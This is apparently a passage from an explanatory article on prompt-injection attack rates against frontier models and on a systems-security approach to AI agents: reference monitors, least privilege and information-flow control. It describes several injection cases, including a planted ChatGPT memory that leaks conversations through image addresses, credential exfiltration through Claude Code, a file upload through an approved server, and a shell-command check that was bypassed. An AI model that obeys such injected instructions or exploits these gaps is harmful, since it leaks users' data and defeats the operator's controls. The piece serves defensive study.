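With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker had a better chance with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. Sol's figures also confirm that attempts aren't independent, because 15 independent attempts with a 3.1% chance each would give a rate of about 38% instead of 20%. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called it the company's most robust so far on this benchmark.

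Opus 5's 0.2% is more comparable to Opus 4.5's result in the repeat test, where attacks already known to work on some model succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. That suggests roughly a tenfold improvement in less than a year, though the sets of attacks differ. Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition is not a fair comparison, because most of those attempts were failures that nobody would reuse.

Some of this improvement may be specific to attacks like those in the benchmark. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models to train against, and holds back part of the data to keep the test fair. New attacks by the same participants could still resemble the old ones. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, whereas the original participants could adjust theirs after seeing how a model responded.

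Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often when they were adjusted to the model. On the benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reported that the rate was 7.03% when Shade adapted its attacks to the model in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced it to 2.09%. Opus 5 did better in web browsers, where attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A test of 129 scenarios can't rule out a true attack success rate of about 2%.

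According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the newer model is better.

Researchers were still breaking strong models in November. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), they tested automated attackers against four versions of Gemini and several open-weight models, and concluded that even the most robust remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers. They switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so their results, like those of the original competition, apply only to the model itself.

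Gray Swan's largest competition so far addresses that limitation. According to Kahn, Indirect Prompt Injection Black opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents running in the software that developers use in their products, so the results should be a better guide to what customers face.

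## The case for securing agents outside the model

Even the most resistant models in these tests sometimes failed, and an attacker can keep trying. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (posted in May 2026 and revised that November), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue that developers should expect the model to fail and make the surrounding software enforce the limits.

The paper is the clearest general statement of views that carries Fu's name, but Fu is seventh of fourteen authors, so the position is best attributed to the group. Its forerunner, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, December 2025), presented much of the same argument. That version had six authors, and Fu joined for a later revision.

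### Why the group distrusts the model

Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of tokens, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are commands. Databases have a similar problem when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, because the database may run part of that text as a command too. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equivalent yet.

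Developers have instead trained models to ignore commands in material marked as data. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, persistent attackers have kept getting past such training without working much harder, as they did earlier with image classifiers. The group conjectures from these past failures, without proof, that attackers always will. The results for newer Claude models suggest that attackers now have to work harder, at least against some developers' models.

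Operating systems deal with unreliable programs by limiting what each one can access. Android, for example, stops an app from opening files that belong to another app, whether or not either app is malicious. The group wants agent systems to restrict the model in the same way. Fu had already worked on confining programs in Playground, an operating system for buildings.

A German group, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), independently reached a similar view in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, and several of their protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. The group concluded that established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities were insecure by design.

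Christodorescu and colleagues consider only attacks by outsiders. They leave hallucination, sycophancy, deceptive behaviour by models and existential risk to the neighbouring field of AI safety, so the paper does not indicate Fu's views on those subjects.

### A monitor between the model and its tools

In the standard design, the untrusted part of a system can only make requests to the trusted computing base, the code and data that must keep working correctly even during an attack. A reference monitor within the trusted computing base approves or rejects each request according to a security policy, which defines what the system allows.

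In the email assistant, the model would be on the untrusted side. If it wrote a tool call to forward a message, the reference monitor would check the recipient against the policy before the software sent anything. A hijacked model could still write a call to forward the user's mail to a stranger, but the call would fail however persuasive the attacker's email was, because the monitor checks only the address.

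The group lists five principles for such a system. The last column applies them to the email assistant.

| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions that its task needs | An assistant that summarises mail can't send or delete it |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted computing base | The assistant can't edit its own list of approved recipients |
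| Complete mediation | Every request goes through the reference monitor | The check on recipients also covers automatic forwarding rules |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data can't reach places where the policy forbids it | Private messages can't leave inside the web address of an image |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | The assistant asks for approval rarely enough that the user still reads the requests |

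Least privilege is not enough when an agent legitimately needs a secret. A coding agent may need an access key to upload a program to a server, so denying it the key would prevent the upload. Information flow control would let the agent use the key but block it from sending the key to any other server.

### The ChatGPT memory leak

Christodorescu and colleagues apply the principles to eleven real attacks. Johann Rehberger, a co-author, had described ten of them on the blog Embrace The Red. In one, a web page could make ChatGPT's Mac app send an attacker everything the user typed from then on, including in new conversations.

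The attack used ChatGPT's "memories", which are notes about the user that the app adds to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the user first asked ChatGPT about a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. These made the model save a false memory containing instructions to leak every later conversation through the web address of an invisible image. Fu's team used the same method to leak data from LeChat.

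Tamper resistance failed because a stranger's web page could write to a store that the app presumably trusted as a record of the user's preferences. The app could have asked the user to approve each new memory, which would have stopped the attack if the user had read the memory carefully. Secure information flow failed because the app could send a private conversation to an unknown server. The app could have prevented that by refusing to load images from servers it didn't trust, whatever the model wrote. The group also mentions least privilege, since the app could contact any server at any time, but leaves it out of the paper's summary table.

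Complete mediation arguably failed too, although the group doesn't list it for this case. OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, but it left the check to each app, and the Mac app came out in 2024 without it. Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. It fixed the Mac app that September, after Rehberger demonstrated the whole attack. The fix blocked the leak through images, but an untrusted page could still write memories.

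The group worked out after the fact how its principles would have stopped these attacks, which is weaker evidence than building the defences and having attackers test them. The cases also came mostly from one researcher's findings, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### Three unsolved problems

A rule about image servers is easy to write, but Christodorescu and colleagues name three problems that researchers must solve before they can write rules for much of what agents do.

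One approach is to separate instructions from data. A processor can mark an area of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so text that an attacker slips in as data can't run as a program. An equally strict rule would get in the way of an agent's work, because agents often have to follow instructions they find, such as those on a web page explaining how to use a service. An agent would need a dependable way to decide which new instructions to follow. Even then, an agent that ignores a stranger's commands could still copy a false account number from the stranger's invoice into a payment.

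Another problem is turning a request in ordinary language into exact permissions. In the revised forerunner, Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. By then the model's input may contain comments by strangers, so deriving new permissions from it is risky. Clearing the input would be safer, but the agent would lose track of its earlier work.

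The 2026 paper sets a standard for a correct translation. If N is the request in natural language and P is the formal policy, the two must agree on every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

N allows a in s ⇔ P allows a in s

Software can evaluate P exactly, but N may contain words such as "sensitive", whose meaning depends on the situation. The group therefore proposes research on weaker standards, including a measurable limit on how far P may depart from N. A second language model could write the policy, but without any guarantee that the policy was right.

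The remaining problem is to track information through a model that blends everything it reads. Suppose the email assistant reads a doctor's letter labelled private and an advertisement labelled untrusted. No current method can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence in the output, so the safe choice is to give the output all the labels of the inputs:

L(output) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ … ∪ L(inputₙ)

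After a few more messages, everything the assistant writes carries every label, so the labels no longer help the monitor decide what to block. The group suggests measuring influence instead, for example by removing one input and checking whether the model's actions change. Progress on such measurements would matter because all eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow, and simple rules, such as the one about image servers, would stop only some of them.

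### Could better models make this unnecessary?

If models became robust enough, developers could avoid most of this work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Simple measures can also help weaker models. In *INFUSE*, explicit warnings in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable.

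Christodorescu and colleagues reply that complete robustness is hard even to define, because whether an instruction is harmful depends on what the user wanted. A security policy also has to capture what the user wanted, so the difficulty affects both approaches.

Their other reply is more convincing. A small change to a model's input can greatly change its behaviour, and attackers can search for the changes that help them. A monitor that blocks 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can look for those. A fixed rule blocks the same request every time, though it only helps if it forbids the right requests.

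The group also doubts that developers can solve the problem by adding more models as guards, because models with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs. In *INFUSE*, two guard models reduced the attack success rate only to about 44%. Both were designed for chat, however, so the result may reflect the choice of guards more than the limits of guard models in general.

Anthropic agrees that a model's own defences aren't enough. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *Imprompter* had assumed that users could be tricked in much the same way. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. It had little reason to suspect an attack because the instruction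 came from the user, but a network rule that blocked unknown servers would have stopped the attack.

### What strict limits cost

One of the best-known designs for securing agents from outside the model is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025. The model writes a plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material, and a separate program prevents that material from changing the plan's steps. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL and a similar design took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. A fixed plan is also unsuitable when the next step depends on what the agent finds, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most current defences can't support such tasks.

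Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured how much usefulness an agent loses under a different design. Their agent writes its actions as small programs, and the software stops any program that would break a security policy. Once the agent reads untrusted data, it has only the privileges of the data's source. To simulate the worst case, they made the part of the agent that read an injected instruction obey it. With the policy on, the system blocked all 735 attacks on each of four models, but the models completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 with it off. The policy reduced the number of tasks each model completed by 33% to 44%.

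The same four models had resisted all 105 attacks in the ordinary version of the test, even without the policy. The policy therefore reduced usefulness while adding protection only against attacks stronger than the standard ones.

Other designs seem to sacrifice less usefulness. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model only extracts the relevant facts, and fixed rules then determine whether the agent may act. Attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time across four models, and the agents remained about as useful as they were under competing defences. CaMeL also stopped most attacks in that comparison, but its agents completed far fewer tasks.

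The type of tool may matter as well. The *INFUSE* team took attacks that had worked on an agent that acts only by running shell commands and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model more structured tools. Only 102 of the 456 replayed attacks (22.4%) worked again, though some might have failed on a second try anyway. A shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that covers every harmful version. Zhou and colleagues give an example from March 2026, when Claude Code checked only the first command on a line and let through forbidden commands that followed a permitted one.

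Developers can leave difficult decisions to the user, but users tire of making them. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. The company then restricted the agent's access to files and the network, which cut permission requests by 84%.

Controls outside the model can also fail. Anthropic's Cowork agent could contact only approved servers, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to run. An attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's server was on the approved list. Anthropic has since added a check on whose key the agent is using.

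Christodorescu and colleagues want controls outside the model in addition to training models to resist attacks, so that an attacker has to defeat several different kinds of defence. In the Cowork case, the network check failed, but a model that ignored the hidden instructions would still have protected the files.
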